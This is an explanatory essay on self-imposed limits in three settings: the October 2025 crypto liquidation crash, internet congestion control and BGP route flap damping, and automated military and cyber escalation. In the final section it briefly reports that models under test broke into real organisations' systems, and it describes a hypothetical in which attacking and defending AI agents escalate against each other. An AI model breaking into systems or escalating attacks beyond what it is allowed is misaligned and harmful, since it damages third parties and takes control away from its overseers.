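The forced closures began to cascade at 20:50 UTC and reached $6.93 billion within 40 minutes, according to Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds*. At 21:16 Hyperliquid, a venue that records trades on a public blockchain, started closing profitable positions as well as losing ones, an emergency measure called auto-deleveraging. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, reported that some of its systems failed briefly after 21:18 and that prices reached their lowest point between 21:20 and 21:21, in a statement reposted by Deep News as *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection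 Measures* (2025). Transfers inside Binance also slowed, so some customers could not add collateral in time.

A second problem began at 21:36, when three tokens that customers used as collateral fell far below their normal values on Binance. This set off more liquidations, although the worst of the general fall was over. By 03:00, Amberdata had counted $9.89 billion in liquidations.

Bitcoin fell to $104,783 at its lowest, more than 14% below its high that Friday, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Smaller coins fell much further. Cryptonewz's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* (2025) puts the average fall across a broad set of tokens at about 47%.

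The $19 billion total is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* attributes more than $10 billion to Hyperliquid and about $2.4 billion to Binance. Its figure for Hyperliquid alone exceeds Amberdata's total for all the venues it counted, so the two counts must differ in what they cover. The total also doesn't measure losses, because liquidation figures give the value of the positions closed, as EconoTimes' *Crypto Liquidations Close Leveraged Positions When Margin Falls Short* explains. The trader in the example above would lose roughly $1,000 but add about $10,000 to the total.

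Researchers cannot easily tell how much of the price fall came from forced selling. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which compares seven crypto cascades, infers the liquidations from other trading data because Binance no longer publishes detailed records of them.

### Different prices on different venues

The coin ATOM fell from about $4 to $0.001 on Binance. *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* reports that it fell by only 20–30% on Coinbase, an American exchange. Binance explained that buyers had almost vanished from some of its markets, so sell orders traded against forgotten offers to buy, some placed in 2019. These offers worked much like the stub quotes of 2010.

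Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps between venues, although their trades can also spread price falls and set off more liquidations. Oramas (2025) reports in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg* that strained systems impaired this trade and blocked market makers on 10 October. According to Unlock Blockchain, many venues also rely on shared price indices, so a disorderly price on one exchange can feed into the triggers on another even if no arbitrageur trades between them.

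Market makers' automated risk controls also reduced their exposure and took liquidity out of the market, according to Binance's later review. MEXC cites data from the firm Kaiko showing that Bitcoin liquidity within 4% of the current price approached zero on most exchanges other than Binance, Crypto.com and Kraken.

Molly White recounts that critics accused the market makers of abandoning their responsibility, and one alleged a coordinated withdrawal. Others saw normal risk management by firms with no duty to support the market at their own expense. Normal risk management seems enough to explain the withdrawal, since American trading firms pulled out at the same time in 2010 without coordinating. In either case, the self-imposed limits mainly stopped firms that would have absorbed the selling, while the liquidation programs still had to sell.

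### How auto-deleveraging works

Liquidation protects a venue only if someone will buy the position at a good enough price. *Auto-deleveraging* is the last resort when nobody will. It works like this:

1. A trader has gone long 100 coins at $100 each with $1,000 of collateral. The collateral runs out at $90, so the venue tries to sell at about $91.
2. The price drops too quickly, and the best remaining offer is $85. Selling there would lose $1,500, which is $500 more than the trader deposited.
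3. The venue's insurance fund, a reserve built up mostly from fees, would normally pay the $500. After many similar losses it has only $200 left.
4. The venue picks another customer who is short 100 coins from $100 and has made a profit. It closes the two positions against each other at $90.
5. The long trader loses exactly the $1,000 deposit and the short trader receives exactly $1,000. The venue owes nothing more.

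The short position would have made $1,500 at the market price of $85, so the short trader has given up $500. But no sell order for 100 coins has reached the market while buyers were scarce. Closing a short position amounts to buying, so the venue has in effect forced the short trader to act as an absorber.

But many traders hold short positions as hedges. Suppose this one also owns 100 coins on another venue and took the short position so that a gain on the contracts would offset any loss on the coins. Once the first venue closes the short, every further fall of $1 costs the trader $100. If the price drops from $85 to $75 before the trader can react, the unprotected coins lose $1,000. To remove that exposure, the trader must sell the coins or open a new short position, and either one is a sale. The first venue has protected itself and kept a sale of 100 coins out of its own market, but an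 equivalent sale may take place on another. A trader who bought the coins with borrowed money may also face liquidation there.

Short traders did not always lose when a venue closed their positions. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Hyperliquid by Jia and others, which found that the venue had closed short positions near the lowest prices. In the example, if the price later recovers to $95, a trader whose short was closed at $90 has done better than one who still holds it. This benefits a trader who was betting on a fall, but it would not have helped a hedger whose coins the other venue liquidated at the bottom.

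### Local rules that changed the amount of forced selling

The venues' liquidation totals do not show which venue handled the evening best. *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* reports larger liquidations on Bybit and Hyperliquid than on Binance, but the sharpest price gaps on Binance. The comparison is rough because the venues had different customers and some had technical failures. Prices also fell sharply on Hyperliquid, where Campbell and colleagues found that several thinly traded coins lost more than half their value. However, some specific rules had fairly clear effects.

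The worst problem was probably Binance's method of valuing collateral. It priced the three tokens from its own thin spot markets (where customers trade the tokens themselves). One of them, USDe, is meant to be worth a dollar. It briefly fell below $0.66 on Binance but fell less on other venues, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Throughout the crash its issuer, Ethena, kept redeeming each token for a dollar's worth of assets, as Blockworks' *Attack on Binance?* notes. A customer with 1,000 USDe as collateral and a $500 loss on a futures position would have an account worth $500 at a dollar a token, but only $160 at $0.66. That could be below the required minimum, and the venue would then liquidate the position even if the price of the underlying coin had not moved.

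Some of Binance's rivals blame it for the whole crash. Loke reports that Star Xu, head of the exchange OKX, accused Binance of turning a normal correction into a catastrophe through "irresponsible marketing campaigns". According to Binance's timeline, the tokens fell severely at least 15 minutes after the market's low, which suggests that the collateral failure was not the main cause. But Binance has an interest in that conclusion, and the failure did cause extra forced selling afterwards.

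Another Binance rule worked in the opposite direction by basing futures liquidations on a *mark price*, which leaves out or discounts abnormal trades. ATOM's momentary price of $0.001 should therefore not have triggered liquidations by itself. Such a filter makes a local trigger harder to set off by accident, but it can also hide a real collapse, as can valuing a token at its redemption price. If Ethena had really been unable to redeem USDe, a venue that kept valuing it at a dollar would have been accepting bad collateral.

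Insurance funds and auto-deleveraging both keep a venue solvent, but they affect the market differently. Binance used about $188 million to cover bad debts, according to *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* by insights4vc. Such a payment covers the loss on a forced sale and leaves other customers' hedges in place, but the sale still pushes prices down. Auto-deleveraging avoids the sale but breaks hedges. A larger fund therefore protects hedgers but does little to slow a cascade.

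### Choosing whose position to close

Researchers have asked whether venues could choose better when they have to close someone's profitable position. Chitra estimates that more than 95% of perpetuals trading takes place on exchanges that use a queue. These exchanges multiply each trader's percentage profit by the trader's leverage and close the positions with the highest scores first. A few smaller venues use a *pro rata* rule, which spreads the closures over all the profitable traders. Campbell and colleagues propose reducing the most leveraged accounts first, and only until their leverage matches that of the next most leveraged account.

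Suppose a venue has to close $600 of short positions. Trader A has a $1,000 position backed by $100 (10 times leverage) and a profit of 5%. Trader B has a $1,000 position backed by $500 (2 times leverage) and a profit of 40%. B's score in the queue is 80 and A's is 50.

| Rule | A's position afterwards | B's position afterwards | Price rise that would wipe out A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | $1,000 | $400 | 10% |
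| Pro rata by position size | $700 | $700 | 14% |
| Most leveraged first | $400 | $1,000 | 25% |

After the queue has closed most of B's position, a sharp rebound could still bankrupt A. The third rule removes most of that danger and doesn't touch B, who would go bankrupt only if the price rose 50%. Campbell and colleagues prove that, for a single coin, this rule minimizes the venue's shortfall whatever the price does next. Traders can't escape the rule by splitting a position among several accounts, because at least one of those accounts will be as leveraged as the original.

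Their test used the first wave of closures on Hyperliquid, about $154 million in the reconstructed accounts. They simulated thousands of possible price moves and compared how much each allocation lowered the venue's expected shortfall. Hyperliquid's actual choices achieved about a third of the best possible reduction. A version of the leverage rule adapted to many coins achieved 90% and took about four seconds to compute, compared with about 32 hours for the best allocation. But the expected shortfall was $538 million under Hyperliquid's choices and $531 million under the best ones, just over 1% lower. The leverage that traders had built up mattered far more than the choice of whose positions to close.

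Chitra asked whether Hyperliquid took too much from the winners. He replayed the 12 minutes from 21:16 to 21:27 in 16 waves and compared the winners' actual wealth with what they would have had if their positions had stayed open and prices had moved the same way. By this measure, the closures cost the winners about $60 million. Chitra estimates that only $15 million was needed, based on the gap between the market price and the price at which the venue closed each position. The excess is $45 million, or up to $51.7 million if the positions are valued a few seconds later.

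That excess depends heavily on how it is measured. The losing accounts' combined deficit was about $100 million, more than the winners lost. The replay also assumes that prices would have been the same without auto-deleveraging. Without it, the venue would have had to sell at least some of the losing positions into a market with few buyers, which would probably have lowered prices further. The evidence that losses were spread unevenly among the winners is more convincing. In a typical wave, the hardest-hit winner lost about 75% under Hyperliquid's queue and would have lost about 12% under a pro rata rule based on position size.

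Chitra proves that a pro rata rule is the fairest under his definition of fairness. He says its main weakness is that cautious traders pay for the risks of reckless ones. If the cautious traders leave, the remaining customers are riskier on average and the next shortfall is more likely. The leverage rule avoids this, and its version for many coins reduces a well-hedged account less. But under any of these rules, a venue can count only the hedges it can see, so it can't spare a trader whose offsetting position is on another exchange.

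### The case for and against a common halt

Prices reached their lowest point half an hour after the cascade began, which was long enough for a 15-minute halt. During such a halt, customers could have added collateral, arbitrageurs could have moved money between venues, and market makers could have checked whether their data were right. Buyers seem to have returned after the American halts of March 2020, which is mildly encouraging. A halt might have reduced the forced selling that followed the tariff news, though it could not have undone the news itself.

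These benefits depend on every venue stopping. If one exchange stops alone, traders can sell on the others, as they could when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in 2010. Leverage makes a lone halt more dangerous in crypto. Suppose the trader with $1,000 behind a $10,000 long position is on a venue that halts after a 6% fall, when the trader still has $400 left. If the coin keeps trading elsewhere and is down 12% when the venue reopens, the trader's deposit is gone and the venue is short $200. A normal liquidation at 9% would have covered the loss, so the halt has created a bad debt and made auto-deleveraging more likely. Traders who expected such a halt would also have good reason to sell before it began.

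Campbell and colleagues cite a related case from an ordinary exchange. In March 2022 a surge in the price of nickel threatened to exhaust the London Metal Exchange's reserves. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades already made, which led to lawsuits and lasting damage to confidence. As the referee of its own venue, the exchange could stop the market there, but it also had to decide whose profits to take away.

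A common crypto halt would need exchanges in many jurisdictions to agree on a trigger, and each would be tempted to stay open and take the trading fees of those that closed. Some venues may have no operator able to impose a halt. Chitra observes that emergency interventions on Hyperliquid were possible because its design keeps certain operations centralised, and that they would be nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange. A halt on only the largest exchanges might still help if they held most of the leveraged positions, but prices would keep falling on the rest. A halt on every venue would probably have reduced the damage on 10 October, but a halt on one or two could easily have increased it.

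Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or more fragmented markets. He was speaking about AI, which he said may bring the speed of today's most liquid markets to less liquid ones, including *over-the-counter* markets, where two parties trade directly. He did not mention crypto, but the October crash illustrates his point about fragmentation.

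### What had changed by late 2026

Most of the known changes are on Binance. It added redemption prices to the indices for the three tokens and set a soft price floor in the USDe index, The Block reports. It had announced a new pricing method for the other two tokens days before the crash. It paid about $283 million to customers whose collateral had lost its value, and the compensation it offered eventually reached around $600 million, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Bloomberg's *Binance Tightens Market Making Rules In Wake of Crash Criticism* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Binance barred market makers from sharing revenue with the projects whose tokens they trade and from working with them to distort liquidity. These rules may prevent some abuses, but they do not require market makers to keep buying in a crash, and none of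 Binance's measures can pause another venue.

Large liquidations have continued. Campbell and colleagues note that venues closed more than $2.56 billion of leveraged positions on 30 January 2026.

Liquidity has recovered unevenly since the crash. In early October 2026, orders within 1% of Bitcoin's price on the main centralised exchanges totalled about $11.7 million, some 75% more than on the day of the crash, according to CFi.CN's *10/10闪崩一年后 比特币和以太币流动性已重建* (2026). Ether's liquidity had grown by a similar proportion. Liquidity for a basket of smaller coins was lower than before the crash and had fallen at each measurement since January 2025. These coins had the largest price falls in 2025, and a forced sale of the same dollar value would probably move their prices further now.

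## Internet traffic: one self-imposed limit that worked and one that backfired

The internet is an unusually clean test of self-imposed limits because nobody can pause all its traffic, whereas crypto exchanges could in principle agree on a common halt. It consists of separately owned networks that pass data to one another. The global routing table listed 77,752 of these networks on 15 January 2026, according to NSRC's *IPv4 R&E Routing Table Report* (2026), and billions of devices send data across them. Standards bodies publish rules for the networks and the devices, but nobody can enforce those rules everywhere.

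Engineers have used two self-imposed limits on the internet for decades. *Congestion control* makes each device slow its own sending when the network is overloaded, and it still keeps the internet working. *Route flap damping* made networks ignore routes that changed too often, but it ended up cutting off working destinations.

### The collapse of 1986

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that routers forward from one link to the next. When packets arrive faster than a router can forward them, it holds the excess in a queue, and once the queue is full it discards new arrivals. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, and the sender resends any packet that isn't acknowledged in time.

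In October 1986 the internet had the first of a series of "congestion collapses". It had 10,000 users at the time, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. The data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and UC Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, as Van Jacobson, who worked at the laboratory, reports in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988).

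Needless resending made the congestion worse. TCP's specification suggested that senders wait twice the average round-trip time for an acknowledgement before resending a packet, but round-trip times vary more as a network fills up. Jacobson calculated that this wait was long enough only until traffic reached about 30% of capacity. Beyond that, senders began to resend packets that were still waiting in a queue. The copies lengthened the queue, which delayed more packets and caused more resending. In one connection Jacobson recorded, only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data, and the sender transmitted some data five times.

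In Jacobson's model of this loop, a factor γ closely resembles the reaction number R. The load in each short period is the new traffic, N, plus γ times the previous period's load. The second term accounts for leftover packets and the resending they cause. If γ is 0.5, the load settles at 2N. If γ is above 1, the queues grow exponentially even if new traffic stays constant.

Resending a missing packet is sensible for any one sender. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in a revised *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, blamed much of the trouble on implementations of the protocols rather than the protocols themselves. Code written in the obvious way could respond to congestion in exactly the wrong way.

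### How senders slow down

Jacobson and Mike Karels, a researcher at the university, made seven changes to the TCP code in Berkeley UNIX, a widely used operating system. The most important ones work like this:

1. The sender tracks how much round-trip times vary, and waits longer for an acknowledgement when they vary more. If it has to resend the same packet repeatedly, it increases the wait exponentially.
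2. A new connection starts with one packet in transit. Each acknowledgement lets the sender put one more in transit, so the number doubles every round trip. This is called slow start, although it is slow only compared with sending a large burst at once.
3. Once the connection is near its limit, the sender adds just one packet per round trip.
4. When a packet is lost, the sender halves the number in transit.

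The better timer had to come first, because under the old one a missing acknowledgement often meant only a delay. Once senders had the new timer, a missing acknowledgement nearly always meant that the packet was lost. Damage in transit destroyed fewer than 1% of packets on most paths, so a loss nearly always meant that a queue had overflowed. Routers already discarded packets when their queues were full, so senders could treat losses as a signal of congestion without any network having to replace equipment.

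Senders raise their rates gently and cut them sharply because a network overloads easily and recovers slowly. Jacobson warned that raising rates by a percentage each time would inevitably make senders overshoot and cause their rates to swing wildly.

### Why the shares even out

Suppose two senders, A and B, share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip. A is sending 80 and B is sending 20, so the link is full. Both lose a packet and halve their rates, which leaves room for 50 more packets. Each sender then adds one packet per round trip, so the link is full again after 25 round trips, or about 1.3 seconds if a round trip takes 50 milliseconds.

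| Times the link has filled | A | B | Gap | After both halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 and 10 |
| 2 | 65 | 35 | 30 | 32.5 and 17.5 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 | 28.75 and 21.25 |
| 4 | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 | 26.875 and 23.125 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves the gap. The shares therefore approach 50 each, although neither sender has any information about the other.

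Chiu and Jain proved this for any number of senders in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*. They compared a wide class of rules for how senders adjust their load in response to network signals. Raising the load by a fixed amount and cutting it by a fixed proportion leads to efficient and fair use from any starting point. Other combinations can fail even in the two-sender example. If both senders raised and cut their rates by a percentage, A would always send four times as much as B. If they raised and cut their rates by fixed amounts, the gap would stay at 60.

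The proof assumes that every sender gets the same signal at the same time. *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* (Gorinsky and Vin, 2002) calls this a well-known unrealistic assumption. A full router may discard a packet from only one sender. If it picks one of the 100 packets at random, the packet is A's four times in five, and A's cut shrinks the gap from 60 to 20. One time in five the packet is B's, and B's cut widens the gap to 70. The average gap afterwards is 30, the same as in the table, because the faster sender loses packets more often. The shares still even out on average, but less smoothly.

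Distance distorts senders' shares of the link more persistently. A sender with a 20-millisecond round trip adds packets five times as often as one with a 100-millisecond round trip, so it usually gets a larger share.

### Why senders comply

A sender gains by ignoring the rule. Suppose A and B have reached 50 each, and B stops halving. At the next loss, A drops to 25 while B stays at 50, and the link fills again with A at 37.5 and B at 62.5. After another loss and refill, A has about 28 and B about 72, and B's share keeps growing. Trading firms face the same incentive problem with halts, and no regulator fines B's owner for ignoring the rule.

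Compliance was widespread partly because most of the 1988 changes benefit the sender that adopts them. On the congested path that Jacobson tested, slow start raised the useful data rate from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second, even counting two seconds lost at the start. Without it, the sender had been wasting its own capacity on needless resending. Of the four rules above, only halving after a loss requires a real sacrifice on behalf of others.

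Most people never decide whether to make that sacrifice, because it is built into their operating system by default. Jacobson and Karels put their code into Berkeley UNIX, and today a few organisations, among them Microsoft, Apple, Google and the developers of Linux, write the sending code for nearly all devices. An owner who wanted to cheat would have to modify the operating system, and would gain only a slightly faster download. The organisations could cheat for all their users, but a company whose code runs on a billion phones would largely be taking capacity from its own customers.

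Some networks also reduce the reward for cheating. A router can keep a separate queue for each connection and serve the queues in turn, a technique called fair queueing. If B then sent too much, it would overfill only its own queue and still get 50. Operators can also cap each customer's rate. These checks are far from universal, so they support the defaults but could not replace them.

Application developers can get around the rule without changing the operating system by opening several connections at once, because the rule limits each connection separately. A program with six connections gets about six sevenths of a link it shares with a program that has one. Web browsers have long done this to load pages faster. It is unfair to other users, but it has not brought back the collapses, because each connection still slows down when it loses packets.

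### What newer algorithms have done to fairness

Companies can also replace the rule openly. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* traces many later designs to a 1994 paper on TCP Vegas, which treated growing delay as a warning before any loss. Google's BBR, part of this line of work, estimates how fast the path can deliver data and how short the round trip is when queues are empty, then sends at a matching rate. CUBIC, the default in Linux, still relies mainly on losses.

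When CUBIC and BBR share a link, each disturbs what the other measures. CUBIC keeps adding packets until the queue overflows, so BBR may never measure the round-trip time with an empty queue. BBR can keep sending through losses that make CUBIC slow down.

Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, worked out the conditions under which competition between BBR and CUBIC makes sending rates swing back and forth instead of settling. Practical networks often meet these conditions. The swings make the sharing of bandwidth less fair, and experiments confirmed the bounds the researchers had calculated for how uneven it becomes. The researchers think designers could use their analysis to remove the swings.

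In Chiu and Jain's argument, senders converge on equal shares only if they follow compatible rules, and self-imposed limits let each company choose its own rules. But uneven sharing is a much smaller problem than collapse. BBR also sends only as much as it estimates the path can carry, so a link shared by BBR and CUBIC still delivers mostly useful data.

### Damping routes that change too often

Networks also react to one another when they exchange routes. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce its blocks of addresses, called prefixes, and to learn which prefixes it can reach through others, as APNIC's *[Podcast] BGP in review for 2025* (2026) explains. A route lists the networks on the way to a prefix. When a link fails, the network behind it withdraws the route, then announces it again when the link recovers. A route flaps when this happens repeatedly.

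In the early 1990s, every router that carried the full routing table had to process each such change. According to RIPE, a forum of mainly European network operators, the load could stop routers from handling other updates or make them drop traffic. This caused further instability, and some routers crashed repeatedly. The ISP Column (2007), by the network researcher Geoff Huston, dates the first presentation of a remedy, route flap damping, to October 1993. Many of the flapping links were old copper circuits at the edge of the network.

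The 1998 standard, Villamizar's *BGP Route Flap Damping* (1998), set out to reduce the load on routers without delaying the recovery of routes that were generally well behaved. Under damping, a router keeps a penalty score for each prefix it hears about from each neighbour. In routers made by Cisco, the default settings were:

- a withdrawal adds 1,000 to the penalty, and a change of path adds 500;
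- the penalty halves every 15 minutes;
- above 2,000, the router ignores the route;
- once the penalty has fallen to 750, or after an hour at most, the router uses the route again.

Suppose a link fails three times, two minutes apart, and recovers after each failure. The first withdrawal raises the penalty to 1,000. It decays to 912 before the second withdrawal raises it to 1,912. It then decays to 1,743 before the third raises it to 2,743. That exceeds the threshold, so the router ignores the route for 28 minutes, until the penalty falls to 750.

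Damping is a halt that each network applies on its own routers, with a clear trigger and restart condition. It is reasonable for a link that really does fail every two minutes.

### One failure that looked like four

The trigger counted changes as they arrived, but one failure can produce many changes as news of it passes through other networks. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) traces this through a small example.

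Five networks are all linked to one another. Network 1 connects directly to a destination, and an outside network, X, can reach it only through network 5. When network 1 loses its link and withdraws its route, network 5 still has backup routes on file through networks 2, 3 and 4. All of them depend on the link that has just failed, but network 5 cannot tell. X therefore receives these messages from network 5 over a minute or so:

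1. The path now runs through networks 2 and 1 (500).
2. The path now runs through 2, 3 and 1 (500).
3. The path now runs through 3, 4, 2 and 1 (500).
4. The route is withdrawn (1,000).

The penalty at X is slightly less than 2,500. If network 1's link is back two minutes later, X still does not use the working route until about 26 minutes after the withdrawal.

Mao and colleagues simulated larger groups in which every network was linked to every other. After network 1 announced its route again, the route came back within 30 seconds without damping, but could take an hour with it, the longest suppression the settings allowed. When they simulated part of the internet's real layout, damping suppressed the good route in 11 of 50 runs, and the average recovery time rose from about 2 seconds to 243.

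More backup paths did not always make the problem worse. In a layout where many of the paths shared the same links, the effect almost vanished once there were more than twelve networks. To estimate how often the problem might arise in practice, the researchers searched one day of routing records from each of two public collections. They found 8,533 and 6,828 sequences of increasingly long paths that could have triggered suppression. The records do not show which routers were using damping, so it is unclear how many of these sequences did trigger it.

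Having many connections normally protects a network from failures, but under damping it could also make a network easier to cut off. The account *it was damp in belleview* (2007), from the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), describes a network operators' meeting that year in Bellevue, near Seattle, which had two internet providers so that one could fail safely. One provider's router repeatedly dropped and restored the meeting's route, other networks multiplied the changes, and several global providers suppressed the meeting's prefix altogether, including the path through the working provider.

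### The advice against damping and the revised thresholds

Operators had seen signs of the problem before the research appeared. A message in RIPE's *Route Flap Damping* (2002) welcomed the study and noted that the forum's recommendations had described the effect, though less clearly, since early 1998. The forum kept recommending damping for several more years.

In May 2006, *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006) changed the advice and recommended against damping because "the cure has become worse than the disease". It cited a measurement in which one withdrawal had produced 41 routing events a few networks away. Routers had also become powerful enough to handle the updates that had once crashed them.

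Mao and colleagues had proposed a fix in which a router adds a penalty only when a route switches between getting better and getting worse. A flapping link causes such switches, whereas networks working through their backup routes after a failure choose a less attractive route each time. The fix required neighbouring routers to send their ranking of each route. In simulation, it restored good routes about as fast as having no damping, and it still suppressed links that really flapped, after at most eight extra messages. But Smith and Panigl reported that operators had not asked for the change and router makers had not built it.

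Later researchers took a simpler approach and raised the threshold. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, report that 3% of prefixes caused 36% of the routing messages at one busy router, so a limit could do some good by catching only the worst. They give these results for one week in 2010:

| Threshold | Prefixes suppressed | Reduction in routing updates |
|---|---|---|
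| 2,000 (Cisco's default) | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the suppression threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 reduces the number of suppressed prefixes by 90% and keeps about 40% of the reduction in updates. Pelsser and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. In 2013, RIPE withdrew its blanket advice against damping, and it also recommends at least 6,000.

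With a higher threshold, routers still count the false changes but allow more of them before suppressing a route. The failure in the five-network example would no longer trigger suppression. But if the 41 events that Smith and Panigl cite were all path changes from one neighbour within a few minutes, they would add about 20,000 to the penalty, enough to exceed either threshold.

### Who still uses it

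For 25 years nobody measured how many networks used damping. Gray, Mosig and colleagues did so in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (2020). They made their own routes flap by repeatedly announcing and withdrawing test prefixes from seven sites around the world for two hours, then stopped and watched public routing records. If a route reappeared much later than normal delays could explain, some network on its path was using damping. They used a statistical method to work out which one, then checked the results against replies from 75 operators. All the networks they had identified in this group used damping, and they had identified 87% of those that did.

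At least 9% of the measured networks used damping. The sample covered fewer than 600 of the internet's more than 70,000 networks, and the measurements could not detect networks that damped only their customers' routes. Feedback from almost 50 operators suggested that about 60% used the router makers' old default settings.

Pelsser and colleagues advised router makers to leave those defaults alone so that a software update would not suddenly change how existing networks behaved. The defaults kept a bad damping threshold in use long after experts had rejected it, whereas in congestion control, defaults spread a good rule to people who had never heard of it.

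Operators still disagree about how common damping is. In March 2026, one wrote on the NANOG mailing list (NANOG, 2026) that almost nobody uses it. Randy Bush (2026), who worked on both the revised thresholds and the measurements, replied with the 9% figure from 2020. Formal advice has moved away from damping again. Acosta and Peirano (2026), in *Those Annoying Noisy BGP Speakers*, say that experts no longer recommend it as standard because it can delay recovery too much. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, is revising its guide to running BGP. The first draft of the revision, announced in IETF's *I-D Action*, still covered damping. The April 2026 draft, Fiebig and Hilliard's *BGP Operations and Security* (2026), does not mention it and says only that operators should keep unstable connections from threatening their routers.

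### What each limit measured

Congestion control measures packet loss, a direct result of the overload it is meant to relieve. When senders slow down, queues shrink and fewer packets are lost, which weakens the signal that triggered the slowdown. The old resend timer instead reacted to delay by sending more packets, which caused more delay. Jacobson fixed the timer before using losses to control the sending rate.

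Damping was meant to detect unstable links, but it counted messages about them, and that count also depended on how many backup paths other networks tried. Damping could also add to the count. When a router suppresses a route it has been passing on, it sends its neighbours a withdrawal, and when it releases the route, it sends an announcement. With Cisco's defaults, the withdrawal adds 1,000 to the penalty at each neighbour that uses damping. Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping behaved as intended only when a route flapped persistently, and that it delayed recovery when a route flapped only a few times.

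The trading firms' halts in 2010 fed their own trigger in a similar way, since each one made further extreme price moves more likely.

A false alarm also does much less harm in congestion control than in route damping. If radio interference destroys a packet, a sender at 50 packets per round trip drops to 25 unnecessarily, but it recovers in 25 round trips and slows only its own transfer. A router that wrongly suppresses a route can cut off someone else's network for up to an hour. A single router can do this if it lies on the only path, so damping can do harm even when few networks use it.

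Pelsser and colleagues note that an attacker can also exploit damping by faking flaps so that other networks suppress a victim's routes. The higher thresholds make this slightly harder, because the attacker has to fake more changes.

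## Cyber operations and incident norms: restraint without a referee

Internet networks mostly harm one another by accident, but governments break into one another's computers on purpose. No authority can order them all to stop, as an exchange can order its traders to stop trading. Each government can hold back only its own operators and programs. AI developers are in a similar position. A developer can stop its own models, but everyone else depends on being warned. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems.

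### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he warned that automated forces could escalate a conflict much as trading programs escalate a fall in prices. Regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too fast, he noted, but battlefields have no such fail-safe. A *flash war* would be a conflict that the two sides' machines start or enlarge before either side's leaders have decided to fight. The argument has four premises:

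1. Fast reactions win fights, so militaries hand decisions over to machines.
2. Nobody can test in advance how two enemies' systems will react to each other.
3. A malfunction can do great harm before a person steps in.
4. Nobody can pause both sides.

The first premise already holds for some weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships. Its crew can set it to fire at incoming missiles by itself, because they could lose the ship while waiting for a sailor's approval.

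Leys also explains that a military can't solve the second problem by making its own systems perfectly predictable, because a more adaptable enemy could exploit them. Experience is of limited help because both sides keep replacing their systems, and lessons from an encounter between two old systems may not apply to new ones.

The third premise comes from an earlier paper, Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which defines a system's *damage potential* as the harm it could do, if it failed, before a person could correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. A weapon that waits for approval before every shot can do little damage before someone notices the fault, but one that fires until somebody intervenes can keep hitting the wrong targets, in the worst case until it runs out of ammunition. If every weapon of that type has the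 same flaw, many may fail at once.

However, most conflicts move much more slowly than markets. A trading program can answer a price change in a fraction of a second, while a military response usually requires ships, aircraft or troops to move and officers to give permission. Suppose each round of retaliation takes six hours and leaders need a day to agree on a ceasefire. With a reaction number (R) of 1.5, one strike grows to about 13 in total over the four rounds in that day. If a round took one minute, the day would have 1,440 rounds, and only the supply of weapons would limit the fighting.

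Slow human decisions also let people act as absorbers by declining to retaliate in a crisis. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction.

Delay is less reassuring in missile defence, where an attack leaves only minutes to respond, and in cyber operations, where nothing physical has to travel. Breaking into a well-defended network has traditionally taken weeks or months of preparation, which gave people time to reconsider. AI agents may shorten that time. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a hypothetical conflict between two states that use agents to attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agents learn that more aggressive attacks get further, and the defending agents learn that striking back protects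 better than blocking, so each side gives the other a reason to escalate. Nobody has publicly documented such a spiral between states, but SIPRI points out that no framework requires or enables developers to test how their agents behave when they interact.

Keeping a person in charge on one side may delay escalation without preventing it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an infantry commander, a mathematician and a former bond trader, argues that commanders with only minutes to respond would probably accept whatever the machine recommended.

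One proposed treaty would put a circuit breaker into every military AI system. The breaker would trip if escalation, measured by factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapons in use, rose too quickly. All sides' systems would then pause or scale back offensive action, but surveillance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

This would be a mandated self-limit, because each side's own software would have to detect the condition and stop. According to the proposal, the limit might favour an aggressor who stays just below the trigger, but the measure could include subtler forms of aggression. Defenders might also suffer some short-term defeats, an acceptable tradeoff under the proposal for keeping a skirmish from becoming a war.

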